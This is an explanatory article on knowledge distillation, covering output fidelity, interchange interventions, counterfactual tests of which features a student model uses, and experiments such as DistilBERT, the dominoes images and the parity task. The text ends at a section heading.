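# Testing whether a distilled model responds to interventions as its teacher does

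## Background on distillation and interventions

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger network, the teacher. Developers use it because large models are slow and expensive to run, and a good student keeps much of the teacher's performance at a lower cost. Distillation is a form of compression, which includes any method of making a trained model cheaper to run.

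Pruning and quantization are two other common ways to compress a model. Pruning removes parts of a trained network, from single connections up to whole layers. Developers usually remove the parts that affect the outputs least, and often train the remaining network further to recover lost accuracy. Quantization keeps every part of the network but stores its numbers with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16. This rounding changes each number slightly, but the model takes up less memory. Developers also combine compression methods. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) describes how the makers of the 4-billion-parameter model Minitron pruned layers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and then distilled the original into the pruned model.

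A distilled model (the student) can give the same answers as the original (the teacher) but compute them differently. The difference may stay hidden until the inputs change, for instance if the student relies on a shortcut that the teacher does not use. Researchers look for such differences by changing either the input or something inside both models and comparing how the two respond.

### The distillation loss

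A classifier produces one score, or logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. A higher value spreads the probability more evenly over the answers.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and usual form, building on work that Rich Caruana and collaborators published in 2006. They argued that the relative probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers carry information about how it generalises, which the correct label alone leaves out. For example, an image classifier shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one still many times larger than that of "carrot". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities of wrong answers are often so close to zero that they hardly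 affect training, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature in both models.

*Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) illustrates the effect of temperature with a three-class example. The teacher gives the classes probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. At a temperature of 3, the same logits produce 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. The order is unchanged, but the combined probability of the second and third classes rises from 0.05 to 0.36.

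The student then learns to match these "soft targets". With $p_i$ for the teacher's softened probabilities and $q_i$ for the student's, the distillation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}} = T^2 \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the student assigns low probability to an answer that is likely under the teacher's distribution. Many papers instead write the loss as a cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus the teacher's entropy, a term that does not depend on the student.

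Suppose the teacher gives the three classes probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, and the student swaps the last two. The student's first choice and confidence still match the teacher's. The KL divergence is about 0.04 whether the temperature $T$ is 1 or 3. At $T = 3$, multiplying by $T^2 = 9$ raises the softened loss to about 0.34, so training penalizes the swap roughly eight times as heavily as at $T = 1$. Hinton and colleagues included this factor because the gradients from soft targets shrink as $1/T^2$. Without it, changing the temperature would alter the balance between the distillation loss and the ordinary loss on correct labels, which developers usually add with a smaller weight.

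At high temperatures, minimising the distillation loss is nearly the same as minimising the squared difference between the two models' logits, including the logits of answers to which the teacher assigns very low probability. At lower temperatures, those answers have little effect on the loss. This helps when the student is very small. In tests on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues found that temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best for a network with 30 units in each hidden layer.

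Distillation's early reputation came from the same tests. Hinton and colleagues found that a large network made 67 errors on the test digits, while a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft targets, it made 74. In another run, they left every 3 out of the student's training data, so the student could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. After they corrected a single bias term, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

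Hinton and colleagues treated a model's knowledge as its learned mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of which parameters implement it. On that view, a student that reproduces the mapping has all of the teacher's knowledge. Research on students' internals examines how the network computes the mapping, which this view leaves out.

The method has since changed for models that write text. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own text and the teacher scores it token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the training data resemble what the student will produce in use. *When Teachers Mislead* (2026) reports that some of the teacher's strongest corrections have little to do with the input, and that a student following them picks up the teacher's biases along with its skills.

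### Layers, activations and attention heads

Most language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and represents each token as a list of numbers. In the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), each list has 768 numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads and a small feed-forward network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

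An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens it can attend to and brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. Some heads put most of their weight on the previous token. The MLP works on each token separately. Heads and MLPs all add their results to a running sum, the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the final sum.

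An activation is the value one of these internal parts takes when the network processes an input. Activations change with the input, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training.

### DistilBERT and DistilGPT-2

This research often uses two student models from the company Hugging Face. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) made one of them from BERT, a Google model that learns language by filling in masked words. They kept the width of BERT's layers but halved their number from 12 to 6, which cut the parameters from 110 million to 66 million.

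Sanh and colleagues initialised the student by copying one of every two teacher layers into it. Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues (2021), in *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models*, list the copied layers as 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11. Sanh and colleagues then trained the student on the same corpus as BERT, which consists of English Wikipedia and a collection of books. The loss had three terms: the cross-entropy with the teacher's soft targets, the ordinary masked-word loss, and a cosine term that pulled the student's hidden states (its activations between layers) towards the direction of the teacher's.

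DistilBERT scored 77.0 on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, compared with BERT's 79.5. This is the source of the often-repeated claim that DistilBERT keeps 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters. Sanh and colleagues also measured how much the score fell when they removed each part of the method. It fell 3.69 points when DistilBERT started from random weights instead of layers copied from BERT, 2.96 without the soft targets, 1.46 without the cosine term, and only 0.31 without the masked-word loss. Copying the layers helped most, so DistilBERT is a poor example of a model that learned from its teacher's outputs alone.

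DistilGPT-2 followed the same pattern. Its teacher is the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads each; the student has 82 million parameters and 6 such layers. According to the model card, Hugging Face's *DistilGPT2*, the training text was OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's own training data. After further training on the WikiText-103 benchmark the student reaches a perplexity of 21.1 against the teacher's 16.3. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

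Accounts of the training differ on whether it included a hidden-state loss. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) describes a student that started from every other GPT-2 layer and trained on two losses, next-token prediction and soft targets. Hugging Face's *Distil* documentation, which covers the whole model family, states that the team applied "the same method" to GPT-2 as to BERT, which would include the hidden-state loss as well.

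A model built from copied layers can also perform well without distillation. Li and colleagues copied six GPT-2 layers into a new model and trained it as an ordinary language model on half of OpenWebText. Its perplexity on WikiText-103 was 45.2, about the same as DistilGPT-2's 45.3, although DistilGPT-2 did better after both models had trained on the benchmark (21.1 against 22.6). Internal similarities between DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 may therefore come from copying layers rather than from distillation.

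### Intervening on a network

An intervention on a network sets its input or an internal value and observes the effect on the output. The simplest interventions change part of the input, such as one word or the background of a photograph, and leave the rest alone. Others set activations, which *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021) breaks into two operations. The first reads the values that a chosen group of neurons takes on some input. The second builds a modified network in which those neurons hold fixed values and everything that depends on them is computed as usual.

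What an intervention can reveal depends on the value used to replace the original activation. Ablation replaces a head's activation with its average over many inputs, which removes the head's specific contribution. An interchange intervention uses the value that the same neurons took on a different input. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with a teacher that completes "I ate some …" while some of its middle-layer activations come from a sentence about water turning solid. In their sketch, the teacher predicts "pizza" and the student, after the corresponding swap, predicts "salad".

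Wu and colleagues used interventions to address a limitation of methods like DistilBERT's. A loss on hidden states pushes the student to copy every aspect of the teacher's activations, whether or not that aspect affects the output. Two activations can look alike but affect the output differently, and changing them shows what effect each has.

### Accuracy, output fidelity and interventional fidelity

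One may want to know whether a student model is right, whether its outputs match the teacher's, and whether it changes as the teacher does.

Accuracy answers the first. It requires correct labels and makes no reference to the teacher.

Output fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's on ordinary inputs, including those the teacher gets wrong. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured it as the share of inputs on which both models rank the same answer first, and as the average KL divergence between their predictions. When they distilled an image classifier into a student of identical design, more distillation data made the student agree with the teacher more often but lowered its test accuracy. The student had been more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if it copies the teacher imperfectly. With a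 stronger teacher, an ensemble of three networks, fidelity and accuracy rose together.

Later results are also mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong correlation between fidelity and the gain from distillation when the student has the same design as the teacher, though agreement never reached 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a weak and statistically insignificant link between agreement and performance for language models on reasoning tasks.

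Agreement figures also need a baseline. Stanton and colleagues consider three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. The middle model therefore looks like a better copy of the strongest, even though neither was distilled from it. Their remedy is to distil a second student, by the same procedure, from an unrelated teacher. If the second student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does, the agreement reflects only that good models tend to be right about the same things.

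Interventional fidelity compares the teacher and student after corresponding changes to both. Suppose both models label the review "The film was not good" as negative. If replacing "not" with "very" switches the teacher's label to positive but leaves the student's unchanged, the two agreed on the original sentence for different reasons. When the change is to an activation, the comparison also needs an alignment, a rule that matches places in the student to places in the teacher. For example, a 6-layer student has no layer 9, so the experimenter has to choose which of its layers to match to the teacher's layer 9.

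### Two senses of "mechanism"

Papers on distillation often ask whether the student has learned the teacher's mechanism, and they use the word in two senses.

In the first sense, a mechanism is the set of input features that a prediction depends on. A classifier may recognise cows by their shape or by the grass they stand on, and these count as different mechanisms even if both classify every test photograph correctly. Two papers study mechanisms in this sense. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) concludes, from experiments with misleading cues planted in images, that a student should match its teacher in "overall prediction strategy" as well as in predictions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) analyses interactions, which are combinations of input elements that jointly affect the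 output. It found that distilled students relied on fewer strong interactions than students trained without a teacher, and that more of those they did rely on were shared with the teacher.

In the second sense, a mechanism is how the internal parts produce the prediction, meaning which heads and MLPs take part and what each passes on to the next. Faumi and Sumanathilaka work with circuits, which they define as minimal parts of a network that are causally sufficient for a given behaviour. Haskins and Adams explicitly distinguish the senses, contrasting their own study of heads and MLPs with earlier work by Cindy Wu and colleagues, who judged student models by their behaviour on counterfactual inputs.

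Researchers change a model's input, for instance by moving a cow in an image to a beach, to find out which features its prediction depends on. They change its activations to find out how its parts produce that prediction. A student that reacts differently from its teacher to a change in the input must also differ from it internally, since the two networks compute different functions. But two networks that both rely on the animal's shape, and respond alike to every change of scenery, can still detect that shape with different parts working in a different order.

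## Why matching outputs does not fix the response to interventions

Three models can add three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, in different ways. The teacher first adds $a$ and $b$, stores the result, and then adds $c$. One student stores $b + c$ and then adds $a$. The other student stores the whole sum and passes it straight to the output. All three models give the correct sum for every input, so both students have perfect output fidelity.

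An interchange intervention distinguishes the models. Each model runs on the base input (1, 2, 3), but its stored value is replaced with the one from its run on the source input (4, 0, 1).

| Model | Stored value, from the source | Still to add, from the base | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, stores $a+b$ | 4 + 0 = 4 | $c$ = 3 | 7 |
| Student that stores $b+c$ | 0 + 1 = 1 | $a$ = 1 | 2 |
| Student that stores $a+b+c$ | 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 | nothing | 5 |

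Without the swap, every model outputs 6. No ordinary input could reveal the difference, because the three models compute the same function.

Most other inputs also produce a mismatch. If the source input is $(a', b', c')$, then after the swap the teacher outputs $a' + b' + c$, while the student that stores $b+c$ outputs $a + b' + c'$. The two outputs are equal only when $a' - a = c' - c$, which happens in 6.7% of swaps if all the numbers are random draws from 1 to 10. The student that stores the whole sum matches the teacher only when $c' = c$, which happens in 10%. These percentages are the students' interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of matched swaps after which two models give the same answer.

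The result also depends on the alignment. If an experimenter replaced both $a$ and $b$ at the input of the student that stores $b+c$, the output would be 7, like the teacher's. This match would not show that the student computes $a+b$, because the student has not added anything at that point.

### Identical outputs in real networks

The adder comes from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which explains how swaps can test whether a network follows a given algorithm, using a network that sums three numbers as an example. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a related example, a small network that takes two true-or-false inputs. This network is correct on all four possible inputs, but its output differs from that of the algorithm under test in 6 of 32 swaps, so its IIA is 81.25%.

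Trained networks are less tidy than the three adders. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained the smallest GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then used swaps to test what each layer held: the separate numbers, the sum of a pair, or the whole sum. Up to layer 4 the numbers were separate, and by layer 11 the model had added all three. In between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the sum of any other pair, probably because GPT-2 has no access to the third number while it processes the second. But no pair fitted every swap, and Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the same layer holds different quantities for different inputs. A student could therefore differ from such a teacher in how often it uses each route, as well as in which routes it has.

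For simple networks, the freedom to change the internals without changing the outputs has an exact form. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, where the output is $W_2 W_1 x$ and the hidden activations are $h = W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1 x$$

The new network has the same output for every input, but its hidden activations are $Qh$ instead of $h$. Swapping the whole hidden layer produces the source input's answer in both networks. Swapping only the first hidden unit usually makes the two networks give different answers, because $Q$ mixes that unit with the others.

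Braun and colleagues also changed the internals of a nonlinear network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They altered its activations on 1,024 images so that a plot of those activations showed two elephants. The network's predicted label stayed the same for every training image.

Ordinary training would not produce the elephants, and Braun and colleagues leave open which of the many equivalent networks training tends to reach. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) describe a case that did come from training. They started with a small network from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolution of images. The network generates a picture of a skull by taking the coordinates of each pixel and outputting its colour. They then trained a second network to produce the same picture, using gradient descent, the standard method. The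 second network is in effect a student of the first, and the picture shows its output for every possible input.

The two networks produced the same skull image with very different hidden units. When Kumar and colleagues varied the networks' weights, changes to the evolved network were much better at altering meaningful features of the image. Training a network on another's complete output can therefore leave their internals very different. The comparison involves tiny networks and an unusual teacher, so it does not show how different an ordinary student would be.

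### When outputs match only on the distillation data

Two models that agree on every input must at least respond alike to every change in the input. Distillation cannot guarantee even this, because it compares teacher and student on a limited set of examples.

Suppose that $a = c$ in every example used to distil the adder. A student that computes $2a + b$ then matches the teacher on all of them and has zero distillation loss. On the input (1, 2, 1), both output 4. If $c$ rises to 3, the teacher's output rises to 6, but the student's stays at 4 because it doesn't depend on $c$.

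Only examples in which $a$ and $c$ differ can separate the two rules, so more examples with $a = c$ would not help. Soft targets give the student more information about each example, but they would not help either, because a student can match the teacher's full distribution on these inputs and still get it wrong on others. Natural data contain similar coincidences, such as cows appearing with grass in photographs, and students can pick up misleading features from them.

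This case is weaker than the three adders, because carefully chosen inputs can expose the difference. It is also far more common, since nobody can distil a language model on every possible text.

### The retention assumption

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, gives a general version of the argument. Let $m$ be the main score on which developers judge a student $S$ against its teacher $T$, such as accuracy. Let $c_i$ be some other capability that matters in use, such as knowing when to decline a question. Wang argues that evaluations of distilled models often rest on a "retention assumption":

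$$m(S) \approx m(T) \;\Rightarrow\; c_i(S) \approx c_i(T)$$

In words, a student that keeps the teacher's score has also kept the capabilities that make the score trustworthy.

To show why this does not follow, Wang collects everything one might measure about a model $M$ on an input $x$ into a vector, $\Phi(M,x)$. One entry is the main score, and each capability $c$ has its own entry, $\phi_c(M,x)$.

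Training and evaluation use only some of these measurements. Call that subset $A$, and let $P_A$ be the projection that keeps $A$ and discards the rest. Distillation tries to make $P_A\Phi(S,x)$ close to $P_A\Phi(T,x)$ on the distillation data, but

$$P_A\Phi(S,x) \approx P_A\Phi(T,x) \;\not\Rightarrow\; \Phi(S,x) \approx \Phi(T,x)$$

Two solid objects can cast the same shadow. Wang measures the remaining difference on a capability $c$ as

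$$\Delta_c(T,S;\mathcal{D}_c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_c}\big[d_c\big(\phi_c(T,x),\, \phi_c(S,x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_c$ is a set of inputs on which the capability matters, and $d_c$ measures how far apart the two models are.

Most of Wang's examples concern behaviour visible in outputs, including calibration, refusals and the choice of evidence to cite. The formula also covers internal swaps. Let $\phi_c$ be a model's answer after a swap, let $x$ be a pair of base and source inputs, and let $d_c$ be 0 if the answers match and 1 otherwise. Then $\Delta_c$ is one minus the IIA. The student that stores $b+c$ has a $\Delta_c$ of 0.933, even though its main score is identical to the teacher's.

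One such counterexample refutes the implication. The argument is purely logical, so it would hold even if every student trained so far had kept all of its teacher's capabilities. It also applies to any finite set of tests, because a student that matches its teacher on a thousand swaps could still differ on the next one. Whether the gap matters in practice is an empirical question.

Wang cites several findings that a student can match its teacher's accuracy and still behave differently when its inputs change. The most specific concern MetaCompress, which tests distilled models of program code by rewriting programs in ways that should not change the answer. It revealed differences in behaviour of up to 62% that accuracy had missed, and students' performance fell by up to 285% more than their teachers' under adversarial attack. Both figures are maxima from one domain, so they show that the gap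 can be large but not how large it usually is.

### How closely students match in practice

In 2021, Stanton and colleagues found that a student often does not match its teacher's outputs, even on the distillation data. The argument so far has assumed that it does. On an easy task, a small digit classifier trained on enough examples agreed with a teacher of the same design on more than 99% of test images. But on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, agreement between a 56-layer student and a teacher of the same design stayed below 80%, even with synthetic images added to the distillation data.

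Lack of capacity could not explain this, because the student was the same size as the teacher. A poor choice of data explained little of it. Stanton and colleagues tried many ways of altering the training images, with an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, and the best produced 86% agreement between student and teacher. Students of an unrelated teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as much as the ensemble's own students did.

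The main cause was that training failed to match the student closely to the teacher even on the distillation data. A 20-layer student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 79% of training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. Agreement approached 100% only when the student's initial weights were already partway to the teacher's final weights. These networks were small by today's standards, and the percentages may not carry over to current language models. Such disagreement still matters for intervention tests, because a student that disagrees with its teacher before any intervention will also disagree after many interventions, whatever its mechanism.

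Better accuracy doesn't prove that a student matches its teacher either. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) tested how much of distillation's benefit comes from the teacher. They trained 4,189 models on images, audio and text, and compared distilled students with two controls. One was trained on the correct labels alone, and the other was distilled from an uninformative teacher that gave every answer the same probability. In their main experiments, all the models had the teacher's design and starting weights. For each teacher, they trained ten students per condition, with the teacher's signal making up 10%, 50% or 90% of the loss.

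The table gives results for one teacher in each setting. Disagreement is the share of test inputs on which the model's top answer differs from the teacher's. For distilled students, disagreement is measured at a teacher weight of 90%. The accuracies of the distilled and uninformative-teacher models are the best over the three weights.

| Setting | Disagreement, labels only | Disagreement, distilled | Accuracy, labels only | Accuracy, distilled | Accuracy, uninformative teacher |
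|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet photographs | 15.3% | 15.1% | 60.5% | 60.5% | 60.7% |
| TinyImageNet, teacher trained on altered images | 19.6% | 13.6% | 64.0% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| Spoken commands | 14.4% | 11.4% | 87.0% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| Shakespeare text | 24.6% | 18.2% | 57.4% | 58.3% | 57.8% |
| ImageNet photographs, smaller student | 26.4% | 23.5% | 68.0% | 70.3% | 68.4% |

In three of the five settings, the uninformative teacher produced the most accurate models. Spreading some probability over all the answers discourages overconfidence, and this alone can improve a network and raise agreement. On spoken commands, the uninformative teacher reduced disagreement from 14.4% to 12.5%, so more than half of the apparent transfer required no information from the real teacher. On Shakespeare, it reduced disagreement by less than half a percentage point, while distillation reduced it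 by more than six.

Where students did become more like their teachers, they copied errors more than correct answers. On Shakespeare, distillation raised agreement with the teacher's wrong predictions by up to 10 percentage points and agreement with its right ones by just over 2. Some of this gap is to be expected. Two models that are both right necessarily agree, so there is less room for agreement to rise on inputs that the teacher gets right. But Mason-Williams and colleagues also point to a cause in the loss itself. Let $q_k$ be the student's probability for a wrong answer $k$, $p_k$ the teacher's, and $\alpha$ the weight on the teacher's signal. At a temperature of 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit for that answer is

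$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = q_k - \alpha p_k$$

Training lowers a logit when the gradient of the loss with respect to that logit is positive. The more probability the teacher gives to a wrong answer, the less training lowers that answer's logit.

They confirmed the effect by planting an error, training a teacher on Shakespeare with every "the" changed to "tha". They then counted how models completed "th". The teacher wrote "tha" 454 times and "the" 285 times. Students with a teacher weight of 90% wrote "tha" 436 times on average, compared with 106 for models trained on labels alone. At a weight of 10%, the students were no different from those models.

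Mason-Williams and colleagues compared only outputs, so their results do not show whether students reused the teacher's internal features. They do show that a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that a student learned anything specific to its teacher. A student can also take on some of the teacher's sensitivity to changes in the input without becoming more accurate. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) examined students that were about as accurate (69.2% to 70.1%) as a network trained without a teacher (70.0%). Images with small changes designed to fool the teacher, known as adversarial images, fooled the students more often than they fooled the independent network.

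*Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) argues that distillation can damage a language model's truthfulness and ethics while leaving perplexity intact, and proposes a small, targeted change to the student's weights as a repair. In tests on GPT-2 students with 120 to 760 million parameters and Qwen students with 200 million to 1.2 billion, the repair improved scores for preferring ethical statements by 5% to 9% and scores for preferring true answers by 2% to 6%. Perplexity worsened by at most 1.6%.

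The experiment compares students before and after the repair but does not compare them with their teachers, so it does not measure how much they lost in distillation. It is still relevant because, if a small change to the weights can shift a model's preferences between true and false answers while barely changing its perplexity, two students with the same perplexity can also differ in those preferences.

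### Whether internals matter if the student does its task

The student that stores $b+c$ adds as well as its teacher, so someone who only wants sums has no reason to prefer either. The same objection applies to real students, since *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* found little link between how closely students copy their teachers and how well they perform. Wang accepts that the main score may be enough for a narrow, low-risk task whose inputs stay the same.

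The objection is weaker when inputs change. If two models agree on every input, differences in their internals cannot make them behave differently, but real students have matched their teachers only on a sample of inputs. Knowing how a student computes its answers can therefore help predict what it will do on other inputs. For example, someone who found that the student trained on the $a = c$ data never uses $c$ could predict its errors before seeing any. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the risk is greatest where training data are sparse. A network may store one rule as several disconnected pieces, each active in a different context, and an unfamiliar input may then fail to activate the right piece. They present this as a hypothesis about large models, and their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture.

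Internals also matter for reusing tools built for the teacher. A probe is a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. Other tools edit particular weights, or add a steering vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. All of these depend on where and how the model stores information. Braun and colleagues trained a linear decoder, a kind of probe, on a network's hidden layer and found that it soon stopped working when they gradually changed the network's weights without changing its outputs.

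Braun and colleagues found a similar effect when they added random noise to the weights of networks with identical outputs. The expected error depended on the size of the hidden activations and of the output weights, and it was much larger for some networks than for others. This matters for compression because quantization also changes a model's weights. Even rescaling a network's units in a way that leaves its outputs unchanged can alter the effect of such changes.

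Developers can fit new probes and steering vectors to the student, but this takes labelled data and testing, and they first have to know that the old tools have failed. A safety monitor built to read the teacher's activations might run on the student without an error and still give meaningless results. An intervention test is therefore useful even if the student's answers are excellent.

A student need not always respond as its teacher does. A student that learned from the "tha" teacher but wrote "the" would fail a comparison with that teacher and be the better model. Some of Stanton and colleagues' student models, distilled from a teacher of the same design, also beat that teacher by failing to copy it exactly. Wang proposes sorting differences into harmful losses, acceptable narrowing, intended corrections and unmeasured differences. An intervention test can establish that teacher and student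 respond differently, but deciding which responds better requires a standard other than the teacher.

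## Counterfactual inputs that show which features a student uses

A counterfactual test set consists of inputs that differ from ordinary ones in one feature. For a classifier of animal photographs, an experimenter lists the features that might affect its predictions, such as the animal's shape, the background and the lighting. The experimenter then changes one feature and keeps the others fixed, for example by pasting the same cow onto a beach. The teacher and the student both classify the original and the edited photograph, and the experimenter compares how much each model's prediction changes.

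Suppose the teacher gives "cow" a probability of 0.98 when the cow is on grass and 0.95 when it is on the beach, while the student gives it 0.97 and 0.30. On the original photograph, their probabilities differ by only 0.01. Moving the cow to the beach lowers the teacher's probability by 0.03 and the student's by 0.67, so the student depends heavily on the grass and the teacher hardly does.

The other features must stay fixed because ordinary beach photographs may also show smaller cows or brighter light, and either could cause the drop. The experimenter can also randomise a feature across the whole test set. With random backgrounds, a model that relies only on the background falls to chance accuracy, while one that relies on shape keeps its score. Average accuracy is a simple measure, but it doesn't show which individual predictions changed.

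### A definition of using a feature

Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, a 2023 workshop paper, turned this procedure into a definition. They treat each input as the product of underlying features, called latents. A vector $z$ lists the values of the latents, and a function $g$ generates the input $x = g(z)$. Let $I$ be a subset of the latents and $z_I$ their values. A model $f$ uses mechanism $I$ on the example $z$ if

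$$f(g(z')) = f(g(z)) \quad \text{for every } z' \text{ with } z'_I = z_I$$

In words, the prediction stays the same as long as the latents in $I$ keep their values, however the others change. For instance, a classifier uses a cow's shape if it labels the image "cow" whatever the background and lighting.

The definition covers changes to several features at once, which matters when any one of several features is enough to produce a model's answer. Suppose a classifier answers "cow" whenever it detects either a cow's shape or grass. For a cow on grass, changing only the background or only the shape leaves the answer the same, so someone who changed one feature at a time might conclude that the classifier needs neither. Under the definition it uses both, because either is enough to produce that answer, and changing both together reveals the dependence.

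On its own, the definition counts a model as using features that don't affect its prediction. A model that uses shape also counts as using shape and lighting together, since holding more features fixed cannot make the prediction change. A model that answers "cow" to every input counts as using every feature. A practical test therefore looks for the smallest set of features that determines the prediction, and checks that changing those features changes the prediction.

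Cindy Wu and colleagues count knowledge as transferred when the teacher and student give the same outputs on systematically generated counterfactual inputs. This is a stricter test than matching outputs on ordinary data.

### The dominoes experiment

To control every feature, the experimenters built images called dominoes from three parts. Each image joins a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes of animals and vehicles, to a clothing picture from Fashion-MNIST with the same class number. The third part is a box of random pixels that covers a piece of the photograph, and its position depends on the class. Any one of these cues is enough to predict the label, and the experimenters can remove each one separately.

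Three cues give seven datasets with at least one cue. The experiment used all seven for training teachers, for distillation and for testing. This gives 49 combinations of teacher and student data, each tested on seven datasets, for a total of 343 test values per distillation loss. Each combination used three random seeds. The mismatched combinations imitate the common situation in which a developer downloads a trained teacher but has no access to its training data. Teacher and student were both ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier.

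The students learned only from their teachers, without the usual extra loss on correct labels. Cindy Wu and colleagues compared the standard distillation loss with two alternatives. Jacobian matching adds a penalty to the standard loss:

$$\lVert J_S(x) - J_T(x) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $J_T$ and $J_S$ contain the derivatives of the teacher's and student's output probabilities with respect to every input value. Two models can agree on an image and still respond differently when one pixel becomes slightly brighter. The penalty makes those responses more similar, much as training on slightly noisy copies of each image would. It concerns small changes to pixels, whereas a counterfactual test can replace a whole feature.

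Contrastive distillation compares the activations in the layer just before the output. An auxiliary function $h$, the critic, takes one set of activations from the teacher and one from the student and estimates the probability that both came from the same image. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{same image}}[\log h] + N\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{different images}}[\log(1-h)]$$

where $N$ is the number of mismatched pairs for each matched pair. The student does well when its activations carry enough information to pick out the teacher's activations for the same image.

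### Simplicity bias and what the other losses changed

Students trained by standard distillation showed simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label and neglect the rest. When the box was present in both the teacher's and the student's data, students learned it to nearly 100% accuracy at the expense of the photograph. The teachers had the same bias, so these students did resemble them.

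Students could also learn features that their teachers had never learned. If the distillation images contained both the box and a clothing cue that was new to the teacher, the teacher could still label them correctly from the box. Because the clothing also predicted those labels, the student could learn to use it. Such a student matches its teacher on the distillation data, but also labels images correctly when only the clothing is present and the teacher has no cue it can use.

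Jacobian matching had subtle effects. Students learned less from cues that appeared only in the distillation data, and in some tests they did better on cues that only the teacher's data had contained. The KL divergence between teacher and student fell when their datasets contained the same cues but rose when the datasets differed. Cindy Wu and colleagues conclude that the method helps when the teacher's data are cleaner than the student's. That conclusion needs qualifying, because the datasets differ in that case too, and divergence rose when they differed.

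Contrastive distillation had a larger effect, strongly suppressing students' use of the box when only one of the two datasets contained it. It also produced the lowest KL divergence of the three losses in every combination of teacher, student and test data. But students trained more slowly, and their accuracy was around 40% lower.

A low divergence can accompany a large loss of accuracy because the KL divergence is much higher for confident mistakes than for uncertain predictions. Suppose a teacher gives the right one of ten classes a probability of 0.95 and splits the rest evenly. A student that puts 0.99 on a wrong class and splits the rest evenly has a divergence of about 6.5, while a student that has learned nothing and gives every class 0.1 has a divergence of about 2.0. A method that makes students less certain can therefore bring them closer to the teacher on average without teaching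 them to use its features. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from reduced certainty.

### The parity task

In a second task, the input is a string of bits, and a control signal selects a few of them. The right answer is the parity of the selected bits, meaning whether they contain an odd or even number of 1s. The string also has extra bits with a simpler parity, which a model can use as a shortcut when it matches the answer. The teacher learned from data without the shortcut. Cindy Wu and colleagues then varied how often the shortcut worked in the distillation data, and tested the students on strings where it matched the answer only by chance.

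Students learned the hard rule at every setting except the one where the shortcut worked in all the distillation examples. Their teacher used only the hard rule, but no example separated it from the shortcut, as with the adder trained only on inputs where $a = c$. When the shortcut failed on some examples, students needed more training steps to learn the hard rule the more often the shortcut worked. Simple feed-forward networks and a small transformer both showed this pattern. Adding the Jacobian penalty to the feed-forward networks reduced the number of steps.

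Cindy Wu and colleagues caution against generalizing from any of these results. They used synthetic data and students of the same design as their teachers, and they stopped training after a fixed number of passes through the data. They suspect that longer training could remove the accuracy penalty of contrastive distillation, but did not test this.

### A planted shortcut in real data

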